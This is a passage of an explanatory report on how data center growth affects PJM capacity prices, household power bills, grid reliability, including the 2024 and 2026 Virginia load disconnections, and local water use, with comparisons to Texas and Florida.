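According to RTO Insider, another trade publication, the monitor also calculated that removing only the forecast data centers from the 2025/26 auction would have lowered the total by about $7.7 billion, compared with $9.3 billion for removing all data centers. The $1.6 billion difference isn't a good measure of what existing data centers cost, because the price curve is so steep that the result depends on which group the monitor removes first.

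The monitor has recommended requiring new data centers to bring their own new generation. That could remove most of the effect of an uncertain forecast but not the effect of existing data centers, as the American Public Power Association reported. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* reports that Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, concluded that three of the four auctions were not competitive, mainly because PJM had included forecast data centers.

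### How 46% and 9% can both be right

The monitor has also published a much smaller number, 9%, for data centers' share of PJM's wholesale power cost from January through July 2026, or $10.48 of $116.53 per megawatt-hour, according to Utility Dive (2026).

The 46% is a share of capacity charges alone, while the 9% is a share of the total cost of wholesale power, which also includes electricity itself and transmission. In the first half of 2026, capacity cost $19.61 per megawatt-hour, or 17% of that total. Data centers accounted for $11.11 of the capacity cost, or 57%, which was just under 10% of the total. Their share of the total fell to 9% once July was included.

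The 57% is higher than the 46% because customers in early 2026 were paying prices from the 2025/26 auction, in which data centers had their largest effect.

The 9% probably understates the effect of data centers, because it leaves out any increase they caused in the price of electricity or the cost of transmission. Electricity was the largest part of the rise in wholesale costs. Its average price rose from $49.21 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $72.68 in the first half of 2026, while total demand grew only 2.5%. But much of the increase came from an exceptional January, when the price averaged $155. Monthly averages from March to June were between $40 and $48, so data centers can't be blamed for the whole increase.

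### What that comes to per person

Spread evenly over four years and PJM's 66 million residents, $29.4 billion is about $111 per person per year, or more than $330 for a family of three.

Few families will see an increase that large on their power bill, because businesses use most of the electricity. The $10.48 per megawatt-hour would add about $110 a year to the bill of a household that uses the national average of 10.5 megawatt-hours. The increase could be larger for a household that uses a lot of power on hot afternoons, or much smaller for one whose utility owns its power plants. Households could also pay some of the rest indirectly if businesses raise prices to cover their own higher bills.

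Both averages combine money customers have already paid with money they haven't. The charges from the July auction don't begin until June 2028.

### Did PJM cause the problem itself?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI and energy, thinks PJM deserves much of the blame. The firm spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing power plants by about 4 gigawatts. They argue that gas turbines produce more power in cold air and that plants have become more reliable in winter since Winter Storm Elliott knocked many of them out in 2022.

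On a steep price curve, 4 gigawatts makes a large difference to the price. SemiAnalysis calculates that better modeling would have saved $6.7 billion in the 2025/26 auction and $4.9 billion in the 2026/27 auction. PJM would have bought only 14 megawatts less power in the 2025/26 auction.

The argument has some independent support. Lahvis and colleagues report that the market monitor also thinks outages in past winter storms may no longer be a good guide to future ones, because PJM now prepares plants earlier. PJM replies that there isn't enough evidence that the problem is fixed, and that ignoring those storms could leave it short of power in the next one. PJM changed how it credits power plants in the same auction in which the price jumped ninefold, so growing demand can't be the only explanation. But Beer and colleagues found that demand growth, mainly from data centers, contributed to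 the jump.

SemiAnalysis and the market monitor can both be right. For 2025/26, the monitor attributes $9.3 billion to data centers and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to bad modeling. Together that's $16 billion, more than the auction's $14.7 billion total. Data centers made supply tight, and PJM's rules then pushed the price extremely high. Either less demand or more credited supply would have brought the price down, so the two estimates overlap.

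One of those rules sets a single price for new and old plants. SemiAnalysis argues that PJM could instead hold separate auctions, so that customers would pay a premium only for new plants. High prices have produced few new plants so far. The July auction attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, and PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that building a power plant on a price guaranteed for only one year is too risky, especially when developers also face slow permits and equipment shortages.

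### The fight over the December auction

PJM scheduled its next capacity auction, covering 2029/30, for December 2026. In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers, asked PJM to prevent excessive prices in a letter titled *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). PJM was introducing stricter checks on the data centers in its forecast. Under the new rules, a large project counts as firm only if its developer has made a financial commitment and also has, for example, a service agreement or a construction commitment. PJM usually doesn't finish a new forecast until February, so holding the auction in December would mean buying capacity before those checks were complete.

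By November 19, state consumer advocates and the market monitor had asked PJM to delay its base capacity auction (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability. On November 27, the advocates for Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois took the request to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM.

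FERC had not acted on it by December 7, according to *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026). Bidding was still set for December 9 to 15, with a maximum price of $337.83 per megawatt per day. That is only 4% above the July price, so the auction can't produce another ninefold jump. But a forecast with fewer data centers might have brought the price well below the cap, and the advocates want those savings.

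### Who pays for the lines

Customers far from data centers can also end up paying for the transmission lines they need. For the largest new lines, PJM divides half the cost among all its zones according to their peak demand. It assigns the other half to the zones it calculates will use the line most. A line that PJM approves mainly to serve data centers in Virginia can therefore add a little to bills in Illinois.

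Transmission has so far contributed much less than capacity to the recent increase in costs. Transmission costs rose 5.6% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while capacity costs tripled. Transmission costs may rise further, because lines take years to build and customers then pay for them over decades.

### A model of Texas

Texas has no capacity auction, so its power plants earn their money mostly by selling electricity, at prices that can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour when supply is scarce. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if developers built all 371 data center projects they had announced in the state, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Existing summer demand on the Texas grid ranges from about 35 to 85 gigawatts.

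The researchers used a computer model to find the cheapest mix of new power plants, batteries and lines to serve the data centers, then compared prices with and without them. In their main case, which uses 2023 weather, the data centers raised household costs by 1.64 cents per kWh from May to October. A home using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $16 more each month during that period. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase, and new transmission for the other 32%.

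Two assumptions about who builds what, and who shares the cost, change the result considerably:

| Case, using 2023 weather | From wholesale prices | From transmission | Total increase, cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case: new gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| Gas plants allowed beside the data centers | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Data centers left out when dividing transmission costs | 1.12 | 0.75 | 1.87 |

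The location of new gas plants affects how much new transmission capacity data centers need. If gas plants can expand only where they already exist, much of the new power has to travel over crowded lines, and 27.2 gigawatts of new transmission capacity are needed in the model. Allowing plants next to the data centers cuts that to 5.4 gigawatts. But if those plants cost 50% more, the total rises almost back to 27.2 gigawatts.

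Texas divides transmission costs according to how much power each customer uses during the highest-demand period in each of four summer months. In the main case, data centers pay about $820 million of the $2.7 billion annual cost of the new lines. A data center could avoid most of its share by switching to its own generators during those four peaks. Other customers would then have to make up the difference, because the lines would still cost the same. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires the state to review this method.

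These results are possibilities rather than forecasts, because many announced projects never get built. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the model used, and a more realistic treatment of scarcity prices more than doubled the wholesale part in some years. The model leaves out winter and data centers that generate their own power. Its average price for the summer of 2021 was very close to the real one, but it matched daily prices poorly.

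In the model, cutting the announced data center demand by three-quarters reduced the wholesale part of the increase by only about 40%, from 1.12 cents to 0.67. The reduction is this small partly because of how the model handles the price cap, so the exact ratio isn't reliable.

### Large-load tariffs

Many utilities now have large-load tariffs, special terms meant to stop very large customers from shifting their costs onto others. They usually require a long contract, a financial guarantee and a minimum payment. In July 2025, for example, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A site that reserved 200 megawatts and used only 50 would pay for 170. Developers that cancel owe an exit fee.

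The tariff seems to have discouraged speculative requests. AEP Ohio had about 30 gigawatts of data center requests before the tariff took effect and about 13 afterward. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project, so making them commit money is a good way to find out which plans are serious.

But AEP Ohio owns lines, not power plants, so the minimum payments it requires from data centers help pay for lines but don't directly affect the price in PJM's capacity auction. The Texas model suggests that even if data centers had paid for every new line, households would still have paid 1.12 cents more per kWh because of higher wholesale prices.

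A utility that owns power plants can require minimum payments for generation as well as lines. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved terms for Dominion Energy that require 14-year contracts, with minimum payments of 85% for lines and 60% for generation. But a power line or gas plant can last 40 years, so if a data center leaves after 14, the remaining customers may have to pay off the rest of the cost unless someone else needs the power.

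### When the data center never arrives

A developer that cancels after signing a contract like AEP Ohio's owes the utility money. One that cancels before signing usually owes little or nothing, even though its project may already have raised the forecast and the price of capacity. Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* reports that none of the seven Maryland data centers in one forecast had a formal agreement with a utility. PJM holds smaller auctions later to adjust for changes in demand, but they don't lower the price PJM already owes the plants it accepted in the main auction.

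PJM wants to hold a one-time "backstop" auction to cover its shortage of about 6.8 gigawatts, with contracts of up to 15 years instead of one. Longer contracts should make new plants easier to finance, but someone would have to pay for those plants for up to 15 years, whether or not the data centers are built.

PJM hasn't settled who would pay. Its board warned that unless states write their own rules, it is "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned," according to Utility Dive. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel objected that PJM would charge the costs to whole zones, so customers other than data centers could end up paying them. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported on September 30 that FERC had approved only part of PJM's plan because of concerns about how the costs would be divided. PJM then postponed the auction.

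### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' energy and infrastructure needs. The promise is broader than most tariffs, since it covers power plants as well as lines. But it is voluntary and doesn't cover developers that didn't sign.

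Bowring told Utility Dive that companies can't keep the promise under PJM's current rules. A company could pay for all its power and every line to its site and still raise the capacity price for everyone else, just by adding demand to the forecast. To avoid that, it would have to add as much new supply as it uses. Buying the output of an existing nuclear plant wouldn't help, because other customers would then need to replace that power.

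Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own new generation, and wants PJM to hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. The PJM Legislators Collaborative (2026), a group of state lawmakers, similarly asked PJM to keep large new data centers out of the main auction until they bring their own capacity. Either change would also protect other customers if forecasts turn out to be too high, as long as the contracts required data centers to pay for any unused plants.

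The technology industry group NetChoice describes the pledge as an assurance that bills won't rise, and argues in *New Study Confirms What We’ve Been Saying* that the evidence supports it. That evidence is the EPRI study, which covers state electricity rates only through 2024, before any of the capacity charges discussed here took effect. It can't show whether companies are keeping a promise they made in 2026.

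### Why Florida is different

Florida is outside PJM. Its regulated utilities own most of the state's generation and don't buy capacity in a regional auction. The large private utilities recover the cost of their plants through rates that the Florida Public Service Commission approves.

As a result, new demand in Florida doesn't raise the price of every existing plant. If data centers push PJM's capacity price up by $100 per megawatt per day, an auction the size of July's pays power plants about $5 billion more a year, and most of that goes to plants that were already running. If a Florida utility builds a new gas plant for a data center, its customers have to cover the cost of that plant, but the old plants cost the same as before. The $29.4 billion figure therefore doesn't indicate what Project Tango would have cost Floridians.

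Florida's customers carry the risk for longer, though, because a PJM auction price lasts one year, while a Florida utility can charge customers for a new plant for 30 years or more. The utility also earns a profit on what it builds, which gives it a reason to be optimistic about how many data centers are coming.

Senate Bill 484, Florida's 2026 data center bill, requires the commission to set minimum terms for large customers so that each pays the full cost of its own service, including new lines and generation. As written, that covers more than AEP Ohio's tariff does. Florida Power & Light, which serves most of Palm Beach County, already has a tariff for very large customers that requires long contracts and minimum payments.

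How well the bill works will depend on how the commission defines "full cost." A utility rarely builds a plant for one customer alone, so regulators have to decide how much of it a data center made necessary. Fuel is another difficulty because Florida utilities generally charge customers for its average cost. If a utility has to run less efficient plants to supply a data center, everyone's fuel charge could go up unless the commission separates the data center's share.

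The commission also doesn't set overall rates for Florida's city-owned utilities and electric cooperatives, which make their own decisions about what to charge.

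## Do data centers make the grid less reliable?

Data centers have made parts of the grid harder to run, but the best-documented incidents don't seem to have cut off power to anyone else. The risk is growing. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Virginia that were using about 3,800 megawatts disconnected without warning, in an incident more than twice as large as any earlier one there. PJM also expects to have less spare generating capacity in 2028 than its own standard requires.

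People who worry about "grid strain" may mean any of three problems. A region can have too few power plants to meet demand on the hottest or coldest days. The lines and substations around a data center can be too small for it, even if the region has enough power plants. Or many data centers can disconnect at the same moment, which leaves the grid with too much power. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

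### Is PJM running out of power plants?

The reserve margin is the generating capacity a region has beyond its forecast peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. If a region expects a peak of 100,000 megawatts and its plants can produce 115,000, its reserve margin is 15%.

PJM (2026) confirmed in July that its auction had left it 6,831 megawatts short for 2028/29, with a reserve margin of 14.7% against a target of 20%. The previous auction fell about 6,500 megawatts short, and the region as a whole had never fallen short before that.

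| Year of service | Target reserve margin | Margin PJM secured |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| 2024/25 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

PJM said it might still meet all demand in 2028/29 despite missing its target, but with slimmer reserves and more risk. Part of the gap comes from a stricter target. A 14.7% margin would have been just enough in 2021/22, according to PJM's auction report, but PJM has since raised the target, presumably because it now expects more plants to fail in extreme cold. If SemiAnalysis is right that PJM undercounts its existing plants by about 4 gigawatts, and the same error affected the July auction, the actual shortfall is less than half the reported one.

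### Forecasts that change within months

The shortfall also depends on unbuilt data centers. The July forecast included 16,436 megawatts of expected growth in data center demand. For each megawatt PJM removes from its forecast, it needs about 0.94 megawatts less capacity under its method of crediting power plants. The shortfall would disappear if about 7,300 megawatts of that growth, or 44%, didn't happen by 2028.

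That could easily happen. PJM had planned to buy about 6,800 megawatts in its special backstop auction to cover the shortfall. By early November, utilities had cut their forecasts for large customers so much that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). That would be a drop of more than 90% in under four months. The shortage isn't necessarily over, because 630 is the low end and utilities can raise their forecasts again. In August, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM said data center demand in its region could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038.

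The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, has to rely on similar forecasts. In its latest long-term assessment, from January 2026, NERC forecasts that summer peak demand will grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years. According to Power Magazine, NERC counts only data centers that have moved past speculation to development commitments, so its numbers are probably lower than the technology industry's. But the cuts in PJM suggest that even utilities' forecasts can change a lot within a year.

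NERC's seasonal assessments depend less on guesses about future construction. For winter 2025–26, NERC expected peak demand to rise by 20.2 gigawatts, more than double the new capacity it expected, and saw an elevated risk of shortages in some regions (Hale, 2025). For summer 2026, it was more concerned about whether the right plants would be available at the right hours than about total capacity, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

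### When the local lines are too small

The summer assessment also singled out far west Texas. Customers there could lose power when wind and solar output is low, because the lines can't bring in enough electricity from the rest of the state. Building power plants elsewhere in Texas wouldn't help without new lines to carry the power.

A line that carries too much current overheats and sags, and an overloaded transformer wears out early. To prevent this, grid operators keep enough spare capacity on their lines that if one fails, the others can carry its share. When a new data center would use up that capacity, the utility normally makes it wait or limits its demand until new equipment is ready. In 2022, Dominion temporarily stopped connecting new data centers in part of Loudoun County, Virginia. A lack of line capacity therefore tends to delay new data centers rather than cause blackouts,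 as long as the utility has judged the limits correctly.

Delays to transmission upgrades can still leave an area more exposed, because the area can import less power and depends more on its own plants. According to PJM's auction report, such delays significantly affected how much power Dominion's zone and parts of the mid-Atlantic could import in 2028/29.

PJM's market monitor asked FERC, PJM's federal regulator, to bar PJM from connecting large new data centers until it had enough power plants and lines to serve them reliably. According to a summary by New York's grid reliability council (NYSRC, 2026), FERC denied the complaint because the monitor hadn't proved that PJM's rules were unreasonable or that PJM was breaking them.

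Local moratoriums can help with crowded lines but not much with a regional shortage. Harford County's ban, for example, keeps data centers off the county's substations, but if a developer builds the same data center in another county in PJM, the region's reserve margin will be no better.

### How 1,500 megawatts left the grid in 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* describes what happened next.

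Automatic equipment switched the line off within a fraction of a second and then tried to switch it back on. Utilities do this because many short circuits, such as those from lightning or a falling branch, clear by themselves. This one didn't, and the repeated attempts from both ends of the line caused a total of six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, during which the voltage nearby fell to 25% to 40% of normal. The utility's protective equipment worked properly every time.

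Backup systems at the data centers took over to protect the servers from the dips. Many use batteries and switch the servers back to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centers also count the dips, and if they detect three within about a minute, they stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and didn't return for hours.

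In all, about 1,500 megawatts of demand disconnected. Power plants were suddenly producing more than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage also rose, to 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally raises it.

NERC concluded that neither rise was large enough to threaten reliability, but it worried that a larger incident could. Grid planners have long prepared for a big power plant to fail without warning, but not for this much demand to disconnect at once. Frequency or voltage that rises too high can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. NERC also warned that data centers could cause problems by all reconnecting at once.

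### The disconnections got bigger

On February 17, 2025, data centers in Dominion's zone dropped another 1,500 megawatts or so of load, according to PJM. Utility Dive reports that NERC counted two incidents that month, one of 1,800 megawatts, probably the same event, and one of 428. In 2025, NERC found two drops of more than 1,000 megawatts and many of more than 100, according to the American Public Power Association.

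The incident of July 22, 2026, was the largest in PJM's history. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure put a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The loss of that demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused data centers using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop of almost 4%, or roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors.

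PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. Its operators cut generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows. The second wave is still a bad sign, because the first data centers to leave the grid created the conditions that made the others leave, without any new problem on the lines. A larger first wave could presumably make more of them leave.

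Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centers are "too sensitive" and should have stayed connected because the grid had cleared the fault normally.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, also thinks the grid shouldn't have had to absorb the loss, but explains the loss differently. In the Power Magazine commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia argues that the 2024 disconnection happened because data centers and utilities had never coordinated their protective systems, not because the equipment was too sensitive, and describes the 2026 disconnection as the same kind of failure. Each setting made sense for the building it protected, because switching to batteries costs a data center almost nothing and a crash can be extremely expensive. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, so thousands of devices now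 react to the same dip in the same way. Savalia wants operators to remove the systems that count dips and to coordinate their settings with the utilities.

Some swings in demand have causes other than faults. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) mentions significant oscillations within seconds, too fast for operators to respond to. AI training is a likely source, because thousands of chips may calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange data.

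### The rules are still catching up

NERC responded on May 4, 2026, with its most urgent type of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven steps for utilities and grid operators, including getting better data on how data centers behave during a disturbance. The utilities and operators had to answer 33 questions by August 3, but they face no penalty for not taking the steps, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Data centers had no obligations to NERC because its standards didn't apply to them.

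On July 16, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data centers and similar customers by December 31. The first set won't include the most relevant rule, a requirement to stay connected through brief dips. PJM expects that rule in 2027. The Texas grid operator's version took effect on August 1, 2026.

In October, NERC asked FERC to approve new categories for registering the owners and operators of these sites, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. Savalia reports that NERC's draft criteria start at 20 megawatts, so the standards could apply to many data centers that aren't hyperscale. But Savalia warns that some existing equipment can't stay connected through a deep dip, and that some of the necessary design changes would take years. New rules may therefore be more effective at future data centers than at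 the ones already clustered in Virginia.

### Do data centers make the power in nearby homes worse?

Electricity should reach a home as a smooth wave that repeats 60 times a second. Electronics often draw current in short pulses, which can distort the wave. Strong distortion can make motors in refrigerators and air conditioners run hot and wear out sooner. Data centers are full of electronics, so they might distort the power that reaches nearby homes.

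The best-known evidence is a December 2024 Bloomberg analysis of data from Whisker Labs, which makes plug-in home sensors that detect electrical fire risks. More than three-quarters of the readings that showed the most distorted power came from within 50 miles of significant data center activity. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, disputed the accuracy of the readings and the assumptions behind them.

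The analysis is weak evidence that data centers were responsible, though ComEd had an obvious interest in the answer. A circle with a 50-mile radius can include an entire metropolitan area, with its factories, trains and millions of other customers. Bloomberg's later article on wholesale prices had the same problem. Distortion also tends to weaken with distance, and a sensor at an outlet picks up distortion from the home's own chargers and appliances. A large data center could plausibly harm homes on the same local circuits, but harm 30 miles away is much less plausible. Utilities could test the claim by measuring distortion at substations and nearby homes before and after a data center opens.

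When a line fails, as in the Virginia incidents, lights in nearby homes may also flicker briefly, but the fault causes this, not the data centers.

### Has anyone lost power because of a data center?

Neither NERC's account of the 2024 incident nor PJM's account of the one in July 2026 mentions homes or businesses losing power because data centers disconnected. Both organizations would surely have noticed a large blackout, but a small one would be easier to miss. If an overloaded transformer fails and a few streets lose power, the utility will probably record an equipment failure without recording whose demand wore the transformer out.

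The summer of 2026 also doesn't show how the grid would perform with too few power plants. PJM had secured a reserve margin of 18.9% for that year, slightly above its target. It has fallen short of its target for later years, starting in June 2027.

### PJM's plan to cut off data centers first

When a grid runs short of power, operators usually first call on customers who have agreed to use less in return for payment. If that isn't enough, they order utilities to cut off groups of customers in turn. A home without power in a heat wave can become dangerous within hours, while a data center usually has generators, so cutting off data centers first seems like an obvious way to protect everyone else.

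PJM's board proposed a version of this in July 2026. New data centers could connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to let PJM cut them off first when the grid was short of power (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). If data centers making up about 7,300 megawatts of forecast demand accepted those terms, PJM would no longer need the missing capacity to protect its other customers.

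FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Federal law generally leaves retail electricity service to the states, so a federal regulator has limited authority to decide which customers lose power first. FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its plan for a registry of such loads.

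The ruling addressed legal authority and fairness, not whether the idea would work. States can write such rules themselves, as Texas did in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. The law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency.

### Flexible data centers, and data centers with their own power

A data center can also help before an emergency begins by postponing AI training or switching to batteries during the few hours when the grid has the least spare capacity. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US grid could meet about 76 gigawatts of new demand without more power plants if the new customers cut their use by an average of 0.25% over the year. They didn't account for limits on transmission lines, so the real figure is probably lower.

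The July disconnection showed that data centers can leave the grid within seconds. Savalia points out that the same equipment could help the grid if data centers disconnected when the grid operator asked and returned gradually. But companies lose money when expensive chips sit idle, and some services can't pause. Diesel generators could keep the servers running while disconnected, but they would add to local air pollution.

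In June, FERC ordered PJM and five other regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. FERC also told them to consider new services for customers that can cut their demand when the grid is strained, according to the law firm White & Case. In November, PJM proposed studying new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand and data centers that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

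Bringing new capacity addresses the shortage most directly, as long as the plant is new and starts running when the data center does. But a data center that stays connected to the grid may still need grid power when its own plant breaks down. It can also still disconnect suddenly, which is partly why the NERC alert covers data centers with power plants next door.

In June, PJM began matching large customers with companies that could build new supply for them, often under contracts of 10 years or more. But equipment backlogs make it hard to build new plants quickly. If most of the forecast data centers open by 2028, cutting their demand at critical hours is probably the only remedy that could be ready in time on a large enough scale.

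## Do data centers leave less water for others?

Data centers make very little difference nationally so far, taking about 0.2% of the water that US public utilities supply. But a town can't easily bring in water from another state, and in a few places one company uses a large part of the local supply. Google's data centers used nearly 40% of the water in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2025. Timing is a more widespread problem, because many data centers need most of their water on the hottest days of the year, when everyone else is using more too.

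Utility records from Oregon and Georgia still show no clear case of households running short of water because an operating data center used it.

### Why a closed loop can still need water

A data center's water use depends mostly on how it gets heat out of the building. The liquid that carries heat away from AI chips usually circulates in a closed loop, so it needs only occasional topping up. Evaporative systems then remove that heat from the building by using up water. Air-cooled, or "dry," systems use almost no water, but they need more electricity and more fans, which can add to the noise. Many newer sites are hybrids that run dry for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather.

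A developer can promise a closed loop and still need a lot of water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center under construction in Indiana with a "closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that recirculates the same water." The data center has reserved 8 million gallons a day from the local water system because it will evaporate water to remove heat on the hottest days.

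Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would use about 1.5 liters for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Figures from major technology companies suggest that evaporative cooling can cut a site's electricity use by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling, especially in summer, though the saving over a whole year can be much smaller. Han and colleagues compared one company's two sites in Nevada and found that the one that mainly used dry cooling consumed 6% to 10% more total energy for the same amount of computing. A county that requires dry cooling to protect its water supply therefore adds to demand on the grid, mostly on hot afternoons.

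### Is Project Tango's figure believable?

The developer of Project Tango said its closed-loop system would need 100,000 gallons of drinking water a day, according to WLRN. The industry usually compares sites by water usage effectiveness, the liters of water a site consumes for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) its computing equipment uses.

100,000 gallons is about 379,000 liters. At a constant 600 megawatts, the site would use 14.4 million kWh a day, so its water use would be about 0.03 liters per kWh. (The 600 megawatts presumably includes cooling equipment as well as servers. Counting only the servers would raise the result slightly, but it would still round to 0.03.)

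That is very low. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a brief by Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) for the Pacific Institute, a water research group, gives a modeled US average of 0.36 for 2023. Han and colleagues calculated 0.55 from the 2024 reports of five of the largest technology companies. Across all 12 companies they studied, the figures ranged from 0.06 to 1.36.

The table applies these rates to a site the size of Project Tango. It assumes a home uses 200 gallons a day, about the figure Hillsboro, Oregon, gives for a typical single-family house.

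| Basis | Liters per kWh | Gallons a day at 600 MW | Equivalent in homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Tango's claim | 0.03 | 100,000 | 500 |
| US average, modeled for 2023 | 0.36 | 1.4 million | 7,000 |
| Five large technology companies, reported for 2024 | 0.55 | 2.1 million | 10,000 |
| All heat removed by evaporation | 1.5 | 5.7 million | 29,000 |

Cooley and Shimabuku also cite a modeled average of 1.8 liters for AI data centers, and attribute it to the denser heat of AI servers. Density can't be the whole reason, since removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes the same amount of water however tightly the chips are packed. Han and colleagues point out that liquid-cooled AI servers can run warmer than ordinary ones, so outdoor air alone can cool them for more of the year.

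Project Tango's claim is physically possible. Evaporating 100,000 gallons a day would remove less than 2% of the site's heat, so dry coolers and chillers would have to remove the rest. The equipment in the developer's sound study was consistent with that. But the unnamed tenant would have made the final choice of cooling system, and it's unclear whether 100,000 gallons was a daily average or a maximum, or what the water was for. The 600 employees might use a tenth of it, and a sealed cooling loop needs very little. The rest may have been for controlling humidity, or for evaporative cooling on the hottest days.

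The Miami Herald's *More AI data centers are coming to South Florida* gives an estimate that a $2.6 billion project in Polk County, in the center of the state, would use 50,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 250 homes. It's hard to say whether the estimate is optimistic without knowing the site's capacity in megawatts. At 300 megawatts, the site would use as little water per kWh as Project Tango. At 50 megawatts, it would use six times as much per kWh, which is still less than half the national average.

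DataOne, the developer of the Vineland data center, has made a similar promise. Its chief executive told WHYY that the 350-megawatt site would need up to 20 million gallons a year, or about 0.025 liters per kWh if it runs constantly at full load. The company plans to use waste heat to extract that water from the air instead of drawing on the local aquifer. This is physically possible, but it would mean collecting up to about 55,000 gallons a day, and so far it is only a plan.

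WHYY also reported that hyperscale data centers can consume up to 5 million gallons of drinking water a day. That's a fair upper limit but not typical. It's roughly what a 530-megawatt site would use if it evaporated water to remove all its heat. Cooley and Shimabuku collected records from 65 facilities around the world, most of them probably large. Averaged over a year, the median facility took in 121,000 gallons a day and the highest 3.9 million.

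### The water used at power plants

Fuel-burning and nuclear power plants also evaporate water for cooling, so generating a data center's electricity consumes water elsewhere. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons on site in 2023 and another 211 billion through power generation, 12 times as much (ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026)). In a newer Harvard estimate covering 472 large data centers, power plants used only about three times as much water as the sites themselves (Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026)). Part of the difference presumably comes from how researchers count evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams.

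A modern gas plant with cooling towers consumes very roughly 0.8 liters of water per kWh. If such plants had supplied Project Tango, they would have evaporated about 3 million gallons a day, 30 times what the developer said the site itself would use. But according to Han and colleagues, power plants mostly use water that isn't fit to drink, and the plant may be in a different river basin. It's reasonable to add the two amounts to judge a data center's total water footprint, but not to judge whether a town has enough drinking water.

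Dry cooling saves water overall, even counting the water used to generate the extra electricity it needs. If a site saves a liter per kWh by giving up evaporation but uses 8% more electricity, a gas plant would evaporate less than a tenth of a liter to supply the extra power. Even at Berkeley Lab's much higher national average for power generation, it would be about a third of a liter.

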